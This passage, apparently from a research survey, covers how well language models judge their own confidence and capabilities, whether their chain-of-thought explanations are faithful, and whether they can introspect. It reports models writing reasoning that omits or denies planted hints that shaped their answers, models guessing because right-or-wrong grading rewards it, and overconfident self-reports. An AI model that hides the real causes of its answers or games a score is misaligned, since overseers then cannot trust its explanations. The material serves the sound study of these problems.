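| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

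The trivia predictor ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with a Brier score almost five times that of the predictor trained on arithmetic. Its errors on unfamiliar tasks were mostly underconfident, and on the passages it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. On the school problems, broader training improved the predictions but turned underconfidence into overconfidence, so a tester could not have known in advance whether to raise or lower the probabilities.

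The predictor responded to information in the prompt. It estimated an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The figure rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the training had included no such articles.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a chat model trained on human preferences. Its probabilities looked badly overconfident, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. Like model B's probabilities in the example, they were wrong but still contained useful information.

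### Stated confidence in newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required picturing moving objects or calculating precisely. Others asked for an exact word in a well-known book, or for something practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

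Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had given that figure as its confidence for every question, it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than if it had given a confidence of 50% every time.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of a random guesser who always says 25%. This comparison is less damning than it sounds. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.24, so missing the 0.1875 mark doesn't prove miscalibration. Flash-Lite's score does, because no calibrated model can do worse than 0.25.

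Models should be less confident on harder questions, but many adjust their confidence too little. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models were overconfident on logical reasoning and on detecting false statements by other models. But on an easy version of a lifespan task, which allowed a margin of 20 years, models stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the others.

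Some newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on questions with clean evidence and with buried evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90–100%. For those answers, its average confidence was about 98%, but only about 82% were correct, with little difference between the two conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

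A small model can do much worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets developers use on its devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but fewer than three in ten of its answers were right. Its confidence also didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance.

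Agreement among repeated answers worked better for this model than stated confidence, and it revealed uncertainty that the model never expressed. Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and measured their consistency. This measure reached an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia, against 0.53 for stated confidence, and 0.79 against 0.52 on school mathematics. When they made the system abstain if its answers disagreed, accuracy on the remaining questions rose from 43% to 83%.

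A model's confidence in its answer is also a poor guide to whether the question has an answer. Wagner sorted questions from SelfAware into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those with no answer. The probabilities that models assigned to their own words separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84 across five models, but separated answerable from unanswerable questions much less well, at 0.54 to 0.67. A model can be as confident in a fluent reply to a nonsensical question as in an ordinary wrong answer.

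A model's confidence does not necessarily predict whether it will stand by its answer, so a tester has to challenge the answer to find out. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was generally more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones, but was extremely susceptible to a user who contradicted it. Gemini 3 Pro had the best confidence score and was also stable when challenged.

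### Forecasting success on longer tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family. On multi-step tasks, where a model has to allow for failure at each step, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. Reasoning models did no better than others, and some did worse.

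Agents can still be overconfident when they judge finished work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini agent reviewing completed work predicted success 77% of the time, when the actual rate was 22%. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs tended to give the best calibration. But this prompt can lower confidence in good and bad work alike, so better calibration alone would not show that the agent got better at telling them apart.

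The hardest recent test, reported in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), used unsolved mathematical problems. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 problems from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model gave a probability for each on 12 August 2026. Copies of the model then worked on the problems until 1 September, using web search, computation and other copies as reviewers. The researchers removed conjectures that already had solutions or were badly worded, which left 87.

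| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The forecasts implied that the model would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine, all of them open conjectures. The forecasts were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.51. Their Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the roughly 0.09 that a forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored. Khaitan and colleagues checked the nine solutions with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, though some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet contain.

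The request may explain part of the overoptimism. It called for a list of 100 problems with forecasts of at least 50%, so the model may have put 50% beside doubtful problems to fill the list, and almost half the forecasts were in the lowest band. But forecasts in the higher bands were also far too optimistic, even though the model got much more working time than one or two sessions.

The AUROC of 0.71 suggests that the ranking was still useful. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The solutions were also not independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Khaitan and colleagues observed that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible way of reducing a problem for a complete proof, which would explain how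 it could recognise promising problems and still overrate its chances.

### Models that set their own limits

In all these tests, someone other than the model decides what counts as success. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) let the model decide. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write tasks that they could do and tasks that they could not. Each impossible task needed a stated reason, such as missing context or reliance on events after the training data ended. Each model later received 400 of its own tasks of each kind and had to attempt each one or decline it with a reason.

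GPT-4o with an elaborate prompt and Mistral Large with a plain one had the highest agreement between the two stages, at 80%. A model that attempted every task would have scored 50%. Models did worst on tasks with missing or incoherent context. When Mistral Large was given the tasks it had written to be impossible for these reasons, it declined only 17% of them on the same grounds.

Kale and Nadadur conclude that models misjudge their own capabilities at least 20% of the time, but their measure does not quite support this. It counts a disagreement even when a model still declines a task it had called impossible, if it declines for a different reason. It also doesn't check whether attempted tasks were done correctly, so when a model calls a task impossible and then attempts it, the test shows a contradiction but not which judgment was wrong.

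To find out which way the models erred, Kale and Nadadur took the share of "possible" tasks that a model later declined, O, and the share of "impossible" tasks that it later attempted, C:

confidence balance = (O − C) / max(O, C).

A positive value means that the model contradicted itself mostly by declining tasks it had written as "possible", and a negative value means that it did so mostly by attempting "impossible" ones. For tasks at the limit of the models' skill or computing power, the average was 0.90 and three of the five models scored 1, so the contradictions were consistently of the first kind. The measure shows little about how common they were. A model that declined 2% of its "possible" tasks and attempted none of its "impossible" ones would also score 1.

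### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model may guess rather than say "I don't know," even when its varying answers show uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guessing partly to how developers grade models.

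Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing raises the expected score however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. A model that always guesses will rank above an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty, and developers who train or select for high scores will favour the model that guesses.

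Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while an abstention still earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

Answering therefore gains points on average exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which does not fit its formula.) At the 75% threshold, a model that is 60% sure would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, and one that is 80% sure would score 0.2.

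Stating the threshold matters because different uses call for different levels of caution. It also lets a tester assess the model without asking it for a confidence figure. The tester asks the same questions at several thresholds and checks whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises, and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough. A model that does both has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

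The argument proves that the usual grading rewards guessing, but it doesn't show that this is why any particular model guesses. Two results are consistent with that explanation. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. In AbstentionBench, reasoning training reduced abstention. But both results could come from other features of the training, such as rewards for a confident tone.

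The remedy also depends on how well a model judges p. Barkan and colleagues found that models chose tasks roughly rationally given their own estimates of success, but did badly because those estimates were too high. At a threshold of 50%, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts also gave it no reason to skip any of the 87 conjectures, so if it had gained a point for each success and lost one for each failure, it would have scored 9 − 78 = −69. Penalties during training can teach a model to be more careful, but during a test they only expose its existing overconfidence. In Barkan and colleagues' experiments, some models, though not all, became less overconfident after seeing their earlier failures.

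### Calibration without introspection

Good calibration helps a user decide when to rely on an answer, by the same arithmetic as the penalty. If a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good, the user should rely on the model only when its confidence is above 90%. The model must be calibrated on the kind of question at hand, since it can be overconfident about law and underconfident about trivia while its confidence still looks accurate on average. It also needs some discrimination, because a model whose confidence is always 60%, like Model A in the example, would never reach this user's threshold.

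A model can estimate whether its answers are right without inspecting its own workings, just as a weather forecaster can be well calibrated about rain without understanding her own brain. It can learn that it usually gets questions about capital cities right and questions about obscure birthdays wrong. P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct, does not depend on the model having written that answer. As Kadavath and colleagues note, a model usually has no explicit way to tell its own words from text that someone else supplied, so it may judge its own answer as it would judge someone else's.

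"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tried to separate a model's self-knowledge from its sense of how hard a question is in general. It compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining data. Each was trained to predict P(IK), the probability that it knew the answer to a trivia question. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on questions that only B got right. Model B's was 48% on questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right. The predictions therefore partly reflected what each model itself knew, but the differences were only 5 and 7 percentage points.

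Kadavath and colleagues also trained two models, A and B, to predict each other's successes, much as Binder and colleagues later did to test for privileged access. Model B predicted B's successes better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85, but both models reached 0.86 in predicting A's successes. Since only B predicted its own successes better than the other model did, B could simply have been better at the prediction task.

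A model's hidden states may hold more general information about how predictable a text is for anyone. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied cases where a model with 7 billion parameters was unsure of the next token. A simple classifier could tell from this model's hidden states whether a model with 65 billion parameters would be almost certain or just as unsure, with an AUROC of 0.93 on a test that left out borderline cases. The small model's hidden states therefore contained information about what a different model would know. A confidence estimate based on that information could be well calibrated without being specific to the small model.

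## Asking a model how it arrived at an answer

Suppose a chatbot recommends one of two flats and, when the user asks why, says that flat has higher ceilings. This may be true and a good reason to choose the flat, but the model might have recommended the same flat if the ceiling heights had been swapped, because it favours whichever flat comes first in the prompt.

Within one conversation, the network can still draw on the hidden states it computed while reading the question and writing the answer, so it may have access to some trace of the real cause. But it can also write a convincing explanation without one, since its training data contain many reasons for preferring one flat to another. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often make up explanations of their own behaviour after the fact.

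Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the answer. To check this, a tester needs to know the cause independently of the explanation. Testers usually supply the cause themselves, by planting a cue in the prompt, training a preference into the model, or altering its hidden states while it runs.

### A cue planted in the prompt

The tester asks a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is C". If the model picks B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The score is the share of these switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint.

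Miles Turpin and colleagues made the design well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of their cues was to make (A) the right answer to every worked example in the prompt. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), cues that suggested an answer significantly shifted the models' choices, but the written reasoning did not mention the cues.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen et al., 2025) applied the design to models trained to reason at length. It found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), which repeated the test on nominally the same model and got 74.8%. The later paper suggests that its hints were more explicit, that its judge model accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated DeepSeek-R1 in the meantime. Neither figure, then,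 is a fixed property of the model. In both tests, though, the model left out the hint in at least a quarter of the answers that the hint had influenced.

Some of the shortfall could come from sampling. Suppose 25 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option when the hint is present, but 5 of 100 would switch anyway on a rerun without it. The hint then didn't cause a fifth of the switches, and a perfectly faithful model would mention it in only 80% of them. As with nonsense questions, the test also needs a control for false alarms, because a model that cited every hint as a reason for its answer would score 100%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) accounted for false positives and still found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models.

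*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw the model's attention to option C, and the model might then find a sound argument for C. The written argument would be part of the cause of the answer, though not all of it. This defence does not cover outright denials, such as those described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, where models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using the hint.

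A hint test also doesn't show whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested this by changing the reasoning instead of the prompt. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's chain of thought, let the model continue, and compared the result with a normal run. To pass, a model had to change its conclusion or its answer in response to the inserted argument. Its reasoning and answer also had to agree in both runs, unless it explained why it had changed its position.

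Twelve open models failed this test in 49.7% of cases, mostly because parts of their output were inconsistent with each other. Failures were most common in mathematics and code. Larger models were not reliably better, and reinforcement learning after supervised training sometimes made the results worse. However, under Han and colleagues' definition, a model also fails if it points out the planted error and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, though most people would call that good reasoning. Such cases cannot account for most of the failures, which were inconsistencies, but they make 49.7% a doubtful estimate of how often written reasoning has no effect on the answer.

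In tests with planted hints, a low score is more informative than a high one. If the score is low even after correcting for chance, the model's explanations leave out a known cause of its answers. A high score gives users some reason to trust the explanations, but it is not evidence that the model has inspected its own workings, because the model could infer the hint's influence by reading the prompt, as anyone else could.

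### Preferences trained into the model

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, kept the cause out of the prompt. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each choice differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For every character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher total

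Σ ωᵢoᵢ,

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, put on a common scale. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense could not reveal his preferences.

After this training, each model made 50 new choices per character, and a regression estimated the weights that best explained them. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making such a choice and report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the weights estimated by the regression.

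| Who gives the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after further training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights at a correlation of 0.54, and about 56% at 0.75. Even perfect reports would have a correlation below 1, because a regression on 50 choices only estimates the weights. The original models' results show that background knowledge barely helped. The trained models could not have worked out the weights by rereading their choices either, because they made their choices and gave their reports in separate conversations.

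The extra training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures are harder to interpret because a model could guess many of its ordinary preferences from what people usually want.

The results look much better than those of Blandfort and Pawar, who found that models were poor at predicting their own tendencies. One possible reason is that training on fifty examples per character instilled a simple numerical rule, while a habit such as giving in to users comes from many parts of training.

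But the training may also have stored the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and the model could then retrieve this fact when asked, without using whatever drives its choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Geiping cites a more general version of the objection, in which a model builds two parallel structures, one that produces the behaviour and another that describes it. The experiment shows that a model can describe a lasting preference it learned only from examples. To find out whether the description depends on a particular internal state, a tester has to change that state and see whether the description changes too.

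### A concept added to the hidden states

Lindsey does this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "bread", he records a model's hidden state after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for requests about other words. While the model reads a new prompt and replies to it, he adds this vector at one of the network's layers, the processing steps that its hidden states pass through in turn:

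h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original hidden state, v is the concept vector and α sets the strength. The text of the prompt stays the same. It explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model and asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning that concept. The last rule excludes replies in which the model noticed the injection by reading its own output. In one such reply, the model denied any injection, compared its mental state to "my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one, so their false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%.

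To check whether an injection makes any "yes" more likely, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also tested whether the model claims a detection because that gives it an opening to talk about the concept. When he invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still reported a detection on nine of 50 trials. Removing the explanation from the prompt had a much larger effect. When he only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

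Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to asking a model "Why did you say that?" He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When he also added the "bread" vector to the hidden states just before the word, the model said it had intended the word. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier hidden states and not just on the text. But the second answer was false, since Lindsey had inserted the word both times.

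### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lindsey's success rate combines noticing an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. The percentages in the first two rows exclude incoherent replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
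| Claims an injection, from worst to best layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Names the right concept, from worst to best layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| Claims an injection when there is none | 0 of 30 trials | 0 of 50 trials |
| Wrong guesses that are "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had a vague impression of the concept, those guesses should have been related to it. Lindsey had noticed something similar in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. When it wrongly claimed that a concept had been injected, it most often guessed "apple" and "elephant".

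A model may not need introspection to name the right concept, because a "bread" vector in its hidden states makes it more likely to write "bread" anyway. To test this explanation, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but mentions of the right concept fell sharply for injections in the middle and later layers. Planting the concept word earlier in the conversation raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4. Correct names also appeared later than wrong ones, after up to about 43 words, depending on the layer, compared with about 12. These results fit a model that detects a disturbance, outputs "apple" by default, and gives the right word only if the injected vector eventually steers it to that word.

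Even the evidence for detection depends on the layer. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself, which suggests that the vector was only making "yes" more likely. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where the two rates differed clearly. In 29% of coherent replies at one of these layers, Qwen still claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have received an injection more often than it made either of these false claims, so some detection remains after these controls, but much less than the raw rates suggest.

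In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model detects injected vectors, mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found features in the hidden states that respond to many different injected vectors and suppress features in later layers that normally make the model answer "no". Naming the concept a vector represents relies on largely separate mechanisms. In some cases, the model detected both a vector and its exact opposite, which a single "yes" direction could not explain.

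The ability to detect injections seems to come from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in 42% of trials without one and in about the same share of trials with one. In OLMo, another open model, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. A chatbot's "no" is therefore weak evidence that its network detected nothing.

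### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results fall short of introspection in a strong sense, and set two conditions for it. Privileged access requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Second-order computation requires the model to represent something about its own processing, for instance that it guessed an answer, and to base the report on that representation.

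Privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a model does depends on its hidden states. A model uses its hidden states to label a film review as positive, but nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain size. The rule might detect injections very reliably without representing anything as its own state. By the same reasoning, Binder and colleagues' self-simulation can provide privileged access without second-order computation, since the model only computes an answer and reads off one of the answer's properties.

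Singh and colleagues applied the privileged-access condition to an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025). Ji-An's team gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and sorted them into two groups according to the model's hidden states. They then put labelled sentences in the model's prompt and had it label new ones. Since the labels came from the model's hidden states, success looked like evidence that it could inspect those states.

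However, a model may be able to infer a sentence's label from its meaning. In one version, the labels came from a classifier trained to separate right from wrong actions, so a model could succeed by judging the action described. Singh and colleagues shuffled the right-or-wrong labels before training this classifier. The retrained classifier's labels still depended on the model's hidden states but no longer on the morality of the action, and the model did little better than always giving the more common label. In another version, the labels followed the main pattern of variation among the hidden states. A simple classifier given only the input token vectors, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model in this version.

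They got a similar result for an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which models had to predict how strongly their hidden states favoured a known fact or a contradicting claim in the prompt. Choosing among three labels, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time for the fact and 42% for the claim. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% and 50% of the time.

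These classifiers show only that a model could pass without inspecting its hidden states. Models might have failed with shuffled labels because they cannot report arbitrary directions in their hidden states, even if they could report more natural ones. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the original results do not demonstrate privileged access.

### Injected thoughts or unusual prompts?

Concept injection satisfies the first condition because the injected vector does not appear in the input. But Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they opened the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and injected nothing. A model that can recognise changes to its hidden states should not report an injection on these trials.

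When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "injection" and "nothing", it reported an injection on none of the normal trials, 10.9% of trials with a real injection, and 48.5% of the gaslight trials. This choice was arguably unfair, though, because neither answer describes a researcher planting an obsession through text.

Singh and colleagues therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third option. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers with one of their two prompts.

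| What the researchers did | Answers "nothing" | Answers "injection" | Answers "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model usually detected a real injection but was almost as likely to attribute it to the prompt. With the other prompt, its accuracy was near chance overall, and it had a strong bias towards answering "injection". None of the models that had reproduced Lindsey's basic result could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

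The result is a serious problem for the claim that these models recognise injections as such, but the test has weaknesses. The gaslight text was visible in the prompt, so a model could have identified those trials just by reading it. Llama chose "nothing" on 55% of them, which suggests it had trouble with the task and not only with introspection. In the main test, injections into Llama also worked best at layer 2 of 80, while Lindsey's worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network. An injection so close to the input may resemble a change in the text more than a later one would.

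Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models because outsiders cannot access their hidden states. Lindsey had made a similar comparison by injecting a concept unrelated to the sentence a model was reading. All his models did better than chance at naming the concept when asked about their thoughts, and they still copied the sentence correctly when asked to repeat it. This is some evidence that the models do not mistake the injected concept for text. But he did not include misleading prompts, so the Claude models might also fail on gaslight trials.

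A model could get a perfect score on the three-way test without meeting the second condition. It could learn separate signs of an injection and of a strange prompt without representing either as a fact about its own processing. The circuit that Macar and colleagues found resembles the imaginary rule in this respect, since a disturbance only removes an obstacle to answering "yes". Singh and colleagues would consider the evidence stronger if the same signal responded to many kinds of abnormal processing, if the model used it for other purposes, such as hedging its answers, and if the signal tracked injections rather than a side effect such as unusually large hidden states.

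### Useful reports without strong introspection

Lindsey claims only a "functional" awareness, meaning that some reports are accurate and depend on the internal states they describe. He says he has not directly demonstrated that the model represents its own states. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) likewise uses a "lightweight" definition of introspection that gives privileged access less importance. Singh and colleagues accept that these researchers define their claims functionally, but object to the stronger reading that a phrase such as "introspective awareness" invites.

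For many purposes, the functional question is what matters. A model that reliably reported tampering would be useful whatever the mechanism, just as a smoke alarm is useful without representing smoke as smoke. But its reports would have to distinguish tampering from other causes. The gaslight trials therefore count against the functional claim too, at least for the open models, because a user who acted on their reports would often look for tampering when the cause was an odd prompt.

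*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more practical standard, under which a model introspects if its reports are more reliable than anything an outsider could find out with the same amount of computation or less. By this standard, the preferences that Plunkett and colleagues trained into models are a promising but unfinished case. An outsider can estimate the weights by watching the model choose. The researchers did this with 50 choices per character but asked for only ten reports. They did not compare the reports with a regression that used about as much computation. If such a regression did worse than the reports, asking the model would be worthwhile even if the model was only retrieving a stored fact about Macbeth.

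Geiping instead trains models to report facts about their internal workings that anyone with full access can check. Some networks process each token with a few of their many specialised parts, called experts, and software can record which ones are used. One of his questions asks which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In one model, a random guess would be right one time in 256. He reports that models quickly learn to answer such questions and that the skill generalises. Researchers can check the answers against the software's independent record, without any artificial injection. But even a perfect list of experts would not show whether the ceilings influenced the recommendation.

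## Familiar problems with one thing changed

In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine, the same sum is 100. Both columns add up to nine (7 + 2, then 2 + 6 plus the carried 1), so each gives a 0 and carries 1. This is the method children learn for ordinary sums, with one number changed. A model that gets the sum right in base ten but never in base nine may know addition only in its most common form.

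The two sums are a matched pair. The tester keeps the reasoning that a problem requires, changes one convention, number, name or premise, and measures the drop in accuracy:

Δ = A(original) − A(altered).

A high score on the original may owe something to familiarity, and the altered version shows how much of the score survives without it.

The two versions should also have different answers. The sum 12 + 13 is 25 in both bases, so a model that ignored the words "base nine" would still get it right. If a tester draws two-digit numbers at random, about 24% of base-nine sums need no carrying, so a model that ignores the instruction would still score about 24%.

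### Changing a rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues altered the rules of 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM-2. The arithmetic task used 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, plain request | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
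| Sums, asked to think step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Sums, step by step after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Naming the next whole number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

GPT-4's score of 23.4% in base nine is close to the 24% baseline, but that may be a coincidence. Claude scored 99.8% in base ten and 0.2% in base nine, which suggests that the test left out sums with the same answer in both bases.

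The last row is a comprehension check. A model might fail at base nine because it overlooked or misunderstood the instruction, so Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions that depend on the same rule, such as which number comes after 18 in base nine (the answer is 20). GPT-4 answered 90% of these correctly, so misunderstanding the rule can't explain most of its drop in accuracy.

GPT-4 judged whether four-move chess openings were legal. Half were, so guessing would give 50%. With step-by-step reasoning, it was right 87.8% of the time under the normal rules but only 53.6% when the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. The same check makes this result more convincing, because GPT-4 correctly answered every question about where the pieces stood after the swap.

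Failing the check can also disqualify a result. Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. Position 4 in "qrstu" is therefore "t" in ThonPy and "u" in Python. GPT-3.5's accuracy at predicting what programs would print fell from 54.0% in Python to 10.6% in ThonPy. But it passed only 25.9% of the simple checks, so it may have scored low because it kept reading the programs as Python. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8%, but it passed 90.9% of the checks, so its drop is much better evidence that it had trouble applying the rule.

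Wu and colleagues also changed the premises of 81 logic problems from sensible ones to ones that contradict common sense, while keeping the logical form. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. This drop is smaller than in chess or programming, perhaps because a model can replace the odd word with a sensible one and solve the original problem. The researchers acknowledge that they found no good way to rule this out.

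### Making the right answer less likely

A tester can also keep the rule the same and change how probable the correct answer is as text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues did this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The best known, rot-13, shifts each letter 13 places, and people use it on internet forums to hide spoilers.

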